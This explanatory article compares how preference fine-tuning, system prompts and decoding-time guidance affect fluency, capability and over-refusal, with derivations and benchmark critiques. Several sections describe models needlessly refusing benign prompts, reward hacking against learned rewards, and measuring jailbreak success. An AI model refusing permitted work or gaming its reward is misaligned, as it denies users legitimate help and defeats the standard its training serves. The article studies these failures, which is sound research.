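# What safety costs in fluency and capability: preference fine-tuning, system prompts and decoding-time guidance compared

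## What are the three methods, and why might safety cost anything on benign prompts?

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, learn to continue text by training on very large collections of human writing. The same training that lets a model explain photosynthesis also lets it produce abuse, convincing falsehoods or directions for making a weapon. Developers therefore use safety methods to make harmful answers less likely. Some methods change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Others leave the weights unchanged and act while the model is in use.

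Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes the model's weights on pairs of answers. A system prompt places instructions before the user's message. Decoding-time guidance alters the calculation while the model generates its answer. Developers adopt these methods because of harmful requests, but the methods also operate on benign prompts, which a safe model should answer normally. A student who wants help with an essay may then get clumsier prose, a wrong fact or a refusal. Experiments can measure how often this happens and under which conditions, but they mostly use open models with about 1 to 14 billion weights, also called parameters. The leading commercial models are larger, and a problem found at 7 billion parameters may shrink or disappear in them.

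### Where each method acts

A model reads and writes text in tokens, units that are usually a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If three candidate tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 1 to the lowest logit raises that token's probability from 9% to 21% and lowers the other two, although their logits have not changed. Adding 1 to all three logits leaves the probabilities the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

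The program that runs the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The probability of a complete answer y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Early tokens strongly affect the rest of the answer. For example, once an answer has opened with an apology, the most likely continuation is a refusal.

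In DPO, developers collect prompts with two answers each, mark one answer as preferred, and adjust the model's weights to make that answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In safety data, the preferred answer to a harmful request is typically a refusal or a harmless redirection. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict human preferences and then train the language model to score well on it. DPO still compares the model with a fixed copy from before the training, called the reference model. After training, the model uses the new weights for every prompt, harmful or benign.

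A system prompt adds text to the model's input, such as an instruction to decline dangerous requests and answer everything else helpfully. The weights and sampling procedure stay the same, so the logits change only because the input does.

Decoding-time guidance changes the computation between input and output, and it has two forms. Logit guidance adds a correction to the logits before the program picks each token. Activation steering acts earlier, in the stack of layers that computes the logits. Each layer produces a long list of numbers (the activations, or internal states), and steering usually adds a fixed vector to one or more of these lists. In both forms, a number called the guidance strength, α, scales the correction. At α = 0, the guided model is identical to the reference model.

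### The alignment tax

Researchers call the capability that a safety method destroys the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a difference between two scores on the same evaluation:

alignment tax = Φ(reference model) − Φ(model after the safety method)

Φ stands for the score on a set of capability tests. If a model's score falls from 70 to 67 points, the tax is 3, and a negative tax means that the method raised the score. Sun and colleagues wrote the formula for changes of weights, but it also works for a system prompt or guidance if Φ scores the model with either one switched on. The result depends on the reference model. Their formal definition starts from a pre-trained model, but their experiments start from chat models that had already had instruction training, so the measured tax covers only the additional safety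 stage.

Two early papers brought the term into common use. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on human preferences. Its scores fell on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), HellaSwag (a test of commonsense sentence completion) and French-to-English translation. Mixing in updates that raised the likelihood of ordinary pre-training text greatly reduced these losses without lowering human labellers' ratings, so at least part of the tax came from the training recipe. Because the training aimed at following instructions in general, the losses don't isolate the cost of safety. The other early paper, on prompting, found a different pattern, which depended on the size of the model.

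The term has since widened to cover more than lost proficiency. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) also counts excessive caution and evasion as part of the tax. It is safer to treat over-refusal, the refusal of benign prompts, separately, because some capability tests cannot detect it. A model could keep its full score on a multiple-choice test that compares the probabilities of four options while refusing a good share of benign prompts in actual use.

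### An objective that all the methods share

Whether safety must reduce fluency or capability depends on what an ideal safety method would do. Suppose a reward function r(x,y) scores each answer y to a prompt x, giving safe answers high scores and harmful ones low scores. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) explain that a model that only maximises expected reward will ideally put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. In practice, the model's text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

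The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from where it started:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E is the average over answers drawn from the new model π, and π_ref is the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a single prompt it is the sum over all answers of π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the divergence as a proxy for how much of the base model's general capability survives. The proxy is rough, because a change of tone can produce a large divergence with no loss of accuracy, while a slight shift of probability at one crucial digit can make an arithmetic answer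 wrong.

The objective has an exact solution, and the derivation in Rafailov and colleagues' appendix is short. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average under π of

r(x,y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of

log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] )

The expression in square brackets resembles a probability distribution over answers except that it does not sum to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all answers, and define

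π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π∗) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π∗, so π∗ is the solution. This result is older than DPO. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives an equivalent proof and traces the result to earlier work that treats control problems as statistical inference.

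The ideal method multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, so an answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) likewise describes this kind of alignment as reweighting responses that the base model already supports. DPO aims for this solution by training the model's weights. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on harmfulness to the same objective and derives a solution of the same form for decoding-time methods, which keep the weights frozen.

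### Why the ideal cost is zero

If every reasonable answer to a benign prompt receives the same reward c, each one's probability is multiplied by the same factor, exp(c/β). If no other answers have noticeable probability, this factor cancels when Z(x) rescales the probabilities, and π∗ is identical to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding to the reward any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the optimal model unchanged. If some unreasonable answers, such as insults, receive less than c, they lose probability and the reasonable answers gain it in proportion, so a reasonable answer that was twice as likely as another remains twice as likely. The ideal alignment tax is then zero, or slightly negative if the answers that lost probability were bad ones.

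The objective also does not require a model to change its responses to benign prompts in order to become safer on harmful ones, because the derivation treats each prompt separately. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gain in reward at the optimum equals β times the Jeffreys divergence, which is the KL divergence from π to π_ref plus the one from π_ref to π. A model must therefore move away from the reference model on some prompts to become safer, but it can do so only on those where there is reward to gain.

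This argument's premise is idealised. Real preference data usually mix safety with helpfulness, politeness and length, and two reasonable answers seldom get exactly the same reward. Some change on benign prompts is therefore deliberate, and a developer may welcome it. The zero baseline applies to a reward that concerns safety alone, and any cost comes from the ways that practice departs from this ideal.

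### A constructed example of a small error

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is about stopping a computer program. Suppose the reference model refuses it 2% of the time, and β is 0.1. The reward for answering should be at least as high as the reward for refusing, but in this example a reward model trained on many violent requests scores the refusal 0.3 higher.

The refusal's weight is multiplied by exp(0.3/0.1) = exp(3), or about 20.1, so it rises from 0.02 to 0.02 × 20.1 ≈ 0.40, while the total weight of all other answers stays at 0.98. After rescaling, the probability of a refusal is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.98), or about 29%, even if the model is perfectly trained and the reward is only slightly wrong.

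The outcome depends only on the size of the error divided by β:

| β | Refusals of the benign prompt (reward error 0.3) |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 3.6% |
| 0.2 | 8.4% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.05 | 89% |

Lowering β from 1 to 0.5 changes almost nothing, but lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the model useless for this question. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss in true reward from training on a faulty reward depends on exp(error/β), so the same fault does exponentially more harm as the penalty shrinks. They propose this as the explanation for reward hacking, in which hard optimisation against a learned reward makes a model worse by the standard the reward was supposed to represent. The proof assumes that the model reaches the exact optimum, which may not happen in real training.

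β is also not the only control over how far a model moves. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping the training once the divergence reaches a given threshold. Long training with a moderate β can thus resemble short training with a small one.

In the example, the other 71% of the responses keep their relative probabilities, so people who get an answer get the same mixture of answers as before. A fluency test on those answers would show no loss. If 80% of the answers are correct, the score on a benchmark of such prompts that marks refusals as wrong would fall from about 78 to about 57 points, a tax of about 22 points. A multiple-choice version that only compares the options with one another would show a tax of zero for the same model with the same fault.

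### Prompting as conditioning

A system prompt has no reward function or β, so it is not obvious that the same objective applies to it. Korbak and colleagues connect the two by reading the formula for π∗ as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π∗ is the posterior. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π∗ is exactly the distribution of the model's own texts given that they are inoffensive. For an absolute rule, such as a ban on swearing, the posterior gives zero probability to every answer that swears and rescales the rest. On this reading, β determines how much weight the evidence carries. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a strong penalty as a modest update and a very weak one as treating the evidence as absolute truth.

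In the Bayesian view, choosing a target distribution is separate from approximating it. Fine-tuning searches for weights that produce a distribution close to the posterior, an approach statisticians call variational inference. Decoding-time methods correspond to sampling. They keep the original model and change how answers are drawn from it. The simplest method discards an unacceptable answer and draws another. Either approach can fail because the target is wrong or the approximation is poor.

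A prompt literally conditions a model. As *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) explains, a model prompted with a context C produces text from P(X|C), whereas fine-tuning on C shifts P(X) itself towards text that resembles C. For example, a model prompted with the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. A model fine-tuned on the same list does not start with 64, though it picks up the counting pattern quickly. Fine-tuning can still be used to imitate a prompt. In a method they named context distillation, Askell and colleagues trained a model to reproduce, without the prompt, the probabilities it had given with the prompt. On many of their evaluations, though not all, it did about as well as the prompted model.

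Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for π∗ to give the reward implied by any altered model, which is β times log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. If π is the model with a system prompt, the implied reward of an answer depends on how much the instructions raise or lower its log-probability. If the instructions leave all reasonable answers to a benign question equally favoured, the cost is zero, as before. But in human writing, a stern warning about dangerous requests tends to precede careful, hedged and sometimes unhelpful replies, and a model that has learned this association may carry the caution over to the question about the Python process. The person who writes the prompt can find out the implied reward only by testing.

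### Where the real costs come from

A misplaced reward can affect every method. In DPO, it can come from the preference pairs, for instance when they include many refusals of alarming requests but few good answers to requests that only sound alarming. In logit guidance, it can come from the model or classifier that supplies the correction. A steering vector computed from two contrasting sets of examples will contain every difference between them, including those unrelated to safety. A system prompt can imply the wrong reward. How much a given error matters then depends on the strength of the intervention. In the simplest form of reward-based logit guidance, α takes the place of 1/β, so increasing α has the same effect on an error as lowering β did in the table.

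The next source of cost is peculiar to methods that modify the network's own workings. The derivation of π∗ assumed that the answers to each prompt could change independently of the answers to every other. A real network has one set of weights for all prompts, and a change that produces refusals of harmful requests can disturb the weights that support arithmetic. Sun and colleagues describe the effect with gradients, the directions in which small changes of the weights alter a loss most steeply. After one safety step of size η, the loss on general tasks changes by approximately

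−η · ⟨g_general, g_safe⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients agree, the safety step also helps general ability. If they conflict, the inner product is negative and the general loss rises.

Sun and colleagues tested this account by removing from each safety update the part that lies along the gradients of general tasks. They trained two open chat models, first by imitation and then by DPO. With the correction, the average gain across their tests rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Interference therefore seems to be part of the problem, although the average covers both safety and general tests and so does not isolate the tax. Sun and colleagues also name other contributors, including the choice of data, a badly specified objective, the calibration of refusals and the sensitivity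 of benchmarks. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) applies a similar correction to models trained for step-by-step reasoning. The correction removes the part of the tax that is proportional to the step size, leaving only smaller terms that depend on the square of the step. But when the gradients conflict severely, it also removes much of the safety update, so protecting capability means giving up some safety.

DPO is the method most vulnerable to such interference. Activation steering leaves the weights fixed but has a related weakness. It applies a fixed vector on every prompt, shifting internal states that the model also uses for ordinary tasks. System prompts and logit guidance avoid the problem.

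Logit guidance has an added difficulty because it works one token at a time, while the reward in the objective applies to a complete answer. The ideal correction to a single token requires averaging exp(r/β) over every possible continuation, and Chittepu and colleagues note that no practical method can compute this average. Guidance therefore relies on a score for the unfinished text. When an answer begins "To kill the", the score may penalize "kill" before the word "process" appears. If it does, guidance lowers the probability of the most natural sentence, and the model continues with a less natural one. Activation steering also intervenes before the answer is complete.

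Methods that judge whole answers avoid this error but need more computation. The standard one is best-of-N, which draws N complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared it with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-N came close to the theoretical maximum reward for every amount of divergence, while both training algorithms fell well short. Approximation error is therefore a problem for fine-tuning too. They left out DPO because it has no explicit reward model, so the experiment did not measure how far it falls from the maximum.

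A system prompt's instructions can compete with the task, because the model has to process the safety text together with the user's request and may give the instructions attention that the request needs. Askell and colleagues looked for this effect in 2021 with a prompt of fourteen sample conversations, about 4,600 words long. On two tests of writing Python functions, their smaller models did noticeably worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, models of all sizes did slightly worse with the prompt. Their explanation is that the long prompt confuses small models. This evidence is early and comes from models without the instruction training that is now standard. The prompt also showed only a courteous assistant at work, with no example of a refusal.

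## How are safety, fluency and capability measured, and what does perplexity miss?

A safety method can damage a model in ways that one test detects and another cannot. The usual test of fluency is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N tokens, each with a probability that depends on the tokens before it,

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ_i log p(t_i | t_1, …, t_{i−1}) )

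Lower perplexity means more predictable text. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens at each step (*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026).

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The sentence's probability is their product, 1/64, and its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or 2.83. If a safety method lowers the first two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, the sentence's probability falls to 1/100 and its perplexity rises to 3.16, but someone reading the model's answers might notice no difference.

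### Three measurements with one name

Researchers use the word perplexity for three different measurements:

| Measurement | Text | Scoring model | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-text perplexity | Human writing, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText | The changed model | Loss of the ability to predict ordinary language |
| Outside-model perplexity | The changed model's own answers | An unrelated model, such as GPT-2 | Garbled output |
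| Reference-model perplexity | The changed model's own answers | The reference model | Drift away from the reference model's usual answers |

Fixed-text perplexity is a natural check on DPO, because DPO changes the model's weights and can make the model worse at predicting ordinary writing. It also works for activation steering if the steering stays on while the model processes the text. A system prompt affects the score only if researchers put it in the context before the text. Even then the result is hard to interpret, because the model is meant to answer users but is scored on predicting text such as an encyclopedia article.

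Methods that act on the output can get misleading perplexity scores. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) compared four ways to make GPT-2 less toxic. One drew ten continuations and kept the least toxic. This selection happens after generation, so the method has the same perplexity on fixed text as the original model, however much it changes the answers. Another, a form of logit guidance called GeDi, had nearly infinite perplexity at its default strength of 30, so Xu and colleagues lowered the strength to 0.3. A few tokens with probabilities close to zero are enough to produce such a score, even though the model would pick other tokens when generating text.

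Perplexity under an outside model can be computed from the finished answers alone, so it works for every method. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) used GPT-2 to score simplified scientific abstracts produced by several models. Llama-3-8B's abstracts had a perplexity of 16, while Phi-3-mini's exceeded 600, which the paper interprets as severe incoherence. Perplexity can reveal a collapse that large, but smaller differences may reflect the scoring model's own biases. If the scoring model isn't given the user's question, the score also can't reflect whether the answer addresses it.

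Reference-model perplexity has a direct connection to the KL divergence. For one prompt, and answers of equal length N drawn from the changed model π,

N · E[log PPL] = KL(π ‖ π_ref) + H(π)

where H(π), the entropy, measures how varied the changed model's answers are. A loss of variety can therefore cancel out a drift. Suppose the reference model gives four one-word answers with equal probability. Each has a probability of 0.25, so its answers have a perplexity of 4. A changed model that always gives the same one of these four answers also scores 4, even though it has lost the other three. The measurement suits system prompts and decoding-time guidance, which keep the reference model intact and available as a scorer. The scorer should see the user's question but not the system prompt, because with the prompt in place it would be scoring its own output.

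### What a good score can hide

Suppose a model needlessly refuses the question about the Python process, and each token of the refusal has a probability of 0.9. The refusal's perplexity is 1/0.9, or about 1.11, a much better score than the 2.83 of the sentence above. A method that replaces useful answers with stock refusals can therefore improve average perplexity. In experiments, safety system prompts improved perplexity but could lower scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge.

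Repetition affects perplexity even more. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) scored 2,786 passages from good Wikipedia articles with a large version of GPT-2. The average perplexity was 412. When they repeated the last ten tokens of every passage twelve times, the average fell to 4.8, and perplexity did not rise for any passage. This matters for activation steering, which can make a model repeat itself. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored the output of models with altered internal states and found that perplexity did not match the coherence of the text. The paper suggests repetition as a possible cause and treats its perplexity results as uninformative.

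Perplexity is less predictable for short text. A stock refusal has low perplexity because its wording is familiar, but most of Wang and colleagues' passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000. Scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. Removing just the final punctuation mark raised the average perplexity from 169 to 280. A safety method that changes the length or punctuation of answers will therefore change their perplexity, even if their quality stays the same.

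Perplexity also mixes up accuracy and confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analyse a model that makes two-way choices, always with the same confidence c, and is right a fraction a of the time. Its log-perplexity is

−a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)

A model that is right 75% of the time with a confidence of 0.75 has a perplexity of 1.75. A model that is right 80% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a perplexity of 2.53, which is worse even though the model is more accurate.

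Perplexity can also hide a decisive error because it averages over tokens. If every token of a 200-token solution has a probability of 0.99, the perplexity is 1.01. If the decisive digit has a probability of 0.01, the perplexity is still only 1.03, but the model will almost certainly write a different digit. Veličković and colleagues prove a related result for a wide class of language models. If such a model can copy some arbitrarily long string of bits correctly and confidently, there are other long strings that it fails to copy while its perplexity on them stays almost as low.

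### Averages over users

A low average perplexity can also hide a large increase for one group. Xu and colleagues measured fixed-text perplexity on harmless tweets in White-Aligned English, equivalent tweets in African-American English, and tweets that mention minority identities. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust GPT-2's internal states during generation, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-Aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets that mention minority identities. With GeDi, perplexity on African-American English was about 3 times that on White-Aligned English at a guidance strength of zero and almost 400 times at high strength.

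A few near-zero probabilities could inflate that last ratio, so the human ratings are better evidence. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 tweets in each dialect with the original GPT-2's, and the detoxified models did worse on prompts in African-American English in topicality, fluency and style. Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and the identity words as signs of toxicity.

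GPT-2 medium has only about 350 million parameters. Later evidence on dialect is mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on preference data machine-translated into African American Language. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. But on pairs of human-written texts, most of the models scored the African American Language version slightly higher.

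### Capability tests

MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GSM8K has school-level arithmetic word problems, and HumanEval has 164 programming tasks scored by running the model's code. Evaluators often score MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four options, so refusals and garbled sentences do not affect the result. GSM8K and HumanEval require complete solutions, so small disturbances accumulate. If guidance ruins one token in a thousand and a single ruined token spoils a solution, only about 82% of 200-token solutions are left intact.

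Scores on small tests are also noisy. For a model that solves half the tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points on HumanEval and 3 points on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. An alignment tax of 3 points on HumanEval could easily be due to chance, although comparing the two models task by task narrows the margin. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. It also cites an analysis of 60 popular benchmarks that found 29 highly saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for small differences to mean much.

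### Over-refusal

XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process or build a weapon in Minecraft. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that complies with everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), who introduced the set, sorted answers by hand into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. For Llama 2 with its original system prompt, the human annotators counted full or partial refusals on 59.6% of the safe prompts, while a search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" found 48.4% and GPT-4 as a judge found 36%. All three methods ranked the five tested configurations in the same order, so the two automated methods may be good enough for ranking models but not for estimating how often they refuse safe prompts.

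*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) found that XSTest had become too easy for newer models. To build a harder test, one language model wrote harmful requests and turned them into harmless ones that still sounded alarming, and three other models voted on which were safe. The benchmark has 80,000 safe prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, and a separate set of 600 toxic requests. Across 32 models, those that refused more toxic requests also tended to refuse more safe ones (rank correlation 0.89), so a low attack success rate alone is weak evidence that a model can tell the two apart. The hard subset consists of prompts that several leading models had already refused, so a 30% refusal rate on it doesn't mean that users are refused 30% of the time. Cui and colleagues note that ordinary prompts rarely trigger refusals. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) adds 580 prompts and a multi-turn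 version.

A count of open refusals leaves out polite evasions. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Gemma-3 openly refused only 38 times in the whole dataset, but it evaded 28.6% of prompts from users who described themselves as Black and 20% from users who described themselves as white. It evaded 5.3% of prompts that only used African-American dialect, close to the 4.3% for control prompts. Refusals also vary by language. According to *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

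### Diversity and judged quality

To detect a loss of variety, researchers draw several answers to the same prompt and measure how similar they are. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) used 16 answers per prompt in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*. One of their three diversity measures converts each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and compares the vectors. A high diversity score is not always good, since 16 different wrong answers would also get one.

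Measuring whether answers have become less useful requires a judge, human or automatic, to compare them with the reference model's answers to the same prompts. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four chat models of 27 to 72 billion parameters with reference copies from which they had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. On XSTest and the ordinary OR-Bench prompts, the safety-trained models refused only slightly more often than the copies, but the judge, GPT-5-mini, still preferred many of the copies' answers, mainly because they contained more usable information. Neither refusal counts nor perplexity would detect this loss of usefulness.

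The loss was larger in most other languages than in English, except in Qwen3, whose safety training seemed to have less effect outside English. Removing the refusal direction might itself have distorted the comparison, so Yoon and colleagues also trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that differed only in whether 20,000 of their training examples concerned safety. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and an average of 41.6% in four other languages, which supports the Qwen3 result. Two identical models would share the wins equally, so a win rate above zero does not by itself indicate a loss. The judge was reasonably reliable, choosing the same answer as a native speaker 88 to 93% of the time when neither called a tie.

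### Measuring safety

The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully, often after an attacker has disguised them. This rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, an attacker with 50 independent attempts succeeds 64% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that the ranking of attacks reversed when the budgets of two of them changed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it validly. To estimate the same quantity, they argue, both rates must be based on the same kinds of harmful goals, the same conditions and the same rules for counting a success.

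The judge is usually another model, and its errors can be larger than the effect under study. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 answers with human labels. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The other three judges, all general chat models, were about as precise but caught only 6 to 65% of the harmful answers. If the true attack success rate were 20% and each judge's precision stayed the same, the classifier would measure a rate of about 23% and the weakest chat model between 1 and 2%.

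*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that automatic judges were barely better than chance on average when checked against 6,642 human labels. But its sample contained only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so it left out plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Judges did better in two other papers. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), GPT-4o agreed with humans on 103 of 132 clear cases, from a sample that deliberately included many disputed answers. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of activation steering in models that process audio, found 90.8% agreement on 500 answers, with 43 false alarms and 3 misses. Even with that level of agreement, the judge's labels gave an unsafe rate of 45%, compared with 37% from human labels.

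Refusal rates are simpler to compute, but a model that steering has reduced to nonsense gives no harmful answers and may appear perfectly safe. *AfriGuard* (2026) warns that poor text in African languages can pass for a refusal and make models look safer than they are. Refusal rates also can't distinguish between models when all of them score perfectly, as happened in a study of Hausa.

Automatic toxicity scores measure offensive language, so polite and accurate instructions for a crime can score well. A harmless tweet in African-American English may also score badly because of the biased labels that Xu and colleagues describe. If the same classifier guides generation and scores the result, a better score may reflect only reward hacking.

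### The smallest credible set

A claim about a trade-off needs at least four measurements, each on both the reference model and the changed model:

- Attack success rate, with a stated number of attempts and a judge that researchers have checked against human labels on answers from both models.
- Full and partial refusals on safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest or OR-Bench.
- Accuracy on a capability test that requires complete answers, such as GSM8K, with refusals counted as wrong and a margin of error.
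- Blind pairwise comparisons of answers to ordinary benign prompts, broken down by language or dialect where the users differ.

Perplexity takes little compute to measure and can show when a model's output collapses into gibberish, but it cannot replace any of the four tests. The system prompt or guidance must be on, at the same strength, in all four. Otherwise a paper could report the safety of strong guidance alongside the fluency of weak guidance. To compare two methods, researchers can tune both to the same attack success rate and then compare the losses in fluency and capability, or vary the strength of each and plot the whole trade-off curve.

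## What does direct preference optimisation gain in safety, and when does it cost fluency or capability?

In most experiments on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, DPO makes the model clearly safer and only slightly lowers its scores on general tests. But it doubled one model's perplexity, left another writing incoherent answers, and in one experiment more than halved the refusal rate that the training was supposed to raise. The form of DPO's loss function, the quantity that training minimises, explains much of this.

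### The loss and one training step

DPO takes the implied reward described earlier, β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term for the prompt, and puts it into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical account of choices between two options. In that account, people prefer answer y⁺ to answer y⁻ with probability σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two rewards and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The subtraction removes the prompt term, and the loss for one pair is

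loss = −log σ(β · Δ)

Δ = log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

Δ is how much the gap between the two answers has widened since training began. The reference model stays frozen, so it provides two constants for each pair as the starting point. β determines how large Δ must become before the loss is small.

In one training step, the program takes a batch of pairs from the data set. For each pair it runs the model on the prompt followed by the preferred answer and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. It does the same for the rejected answer, subtracts the reference model's totals and computes Δ. It then moves the weights a small distance in the direction

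β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(y⁺|x) − ∇ log π(y⁻|x)]

where ∇ stands for the gradient. The bracket pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−βΔ) starts at 0.5, because Δ is zero while the model and the reference model are identical, and it shrinks as the gap widens, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model doesn't yet separate. The model writes nothing of its own during the step. It only scores answers that are already in the data.

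Suppose both answers have 10 tokens and a log-probability of −10, and β is 0.1. The table shows two ways in which training could change them:

| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Δ | Loss | Perplexity of the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0.693 | 2.72 |
| Both fall | −12 | −20 | 8 | 0.371 | 3.32 |
| Preferred rises, rejected falls | −6 | −14 | 8 | 0.371 | 1.82 |

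The DPO loss falls by the same amount in the middle and last rows because it depends only on the gap. But in the middle row, the preferred answer has become about seven times less likely than before, and its perplexity has risen by more than a fifth.

### Where the lost probability goes

A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if the model now gives an equally good answer in other words. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this fall likelihood displacement and study when it happens. They describe it as catastrophic when the probability moves to answers with a very different or opposite meaning.

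A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model chooses between "No", "Never" and "Yes", and each word's logit is a single internal number h multiplied by a fixed weight: −1 for "No", −2 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". At h = 0, each word has a probability of one third. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" increases the difference between their logits. That difference is −h − (−2h) = h, so training raises h. At h = 1, the probabilities are 11% for "No", 4% for "Never" and 84% for "Yes". "No" is now almost three times as likely as "Never", as intended, but the model usually outputs "Yes".

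The same reasoning applies to real models, which have thousands of internal numbers instead of one. The subtraction cancels out what two similar answers have in common, and the remaining direction may favour something unrelated to either. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on a single prompt and a single pair of one-word answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that became more likely were harmless variants such as the lowercase "yes".

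The same thing happened with refusals. For each harmful prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the researchers sampled two answers from a chat model that already had safety training, and marked refusals as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so another model chose between them. DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops on new prompts were similar. The training aimed only to teach refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result.

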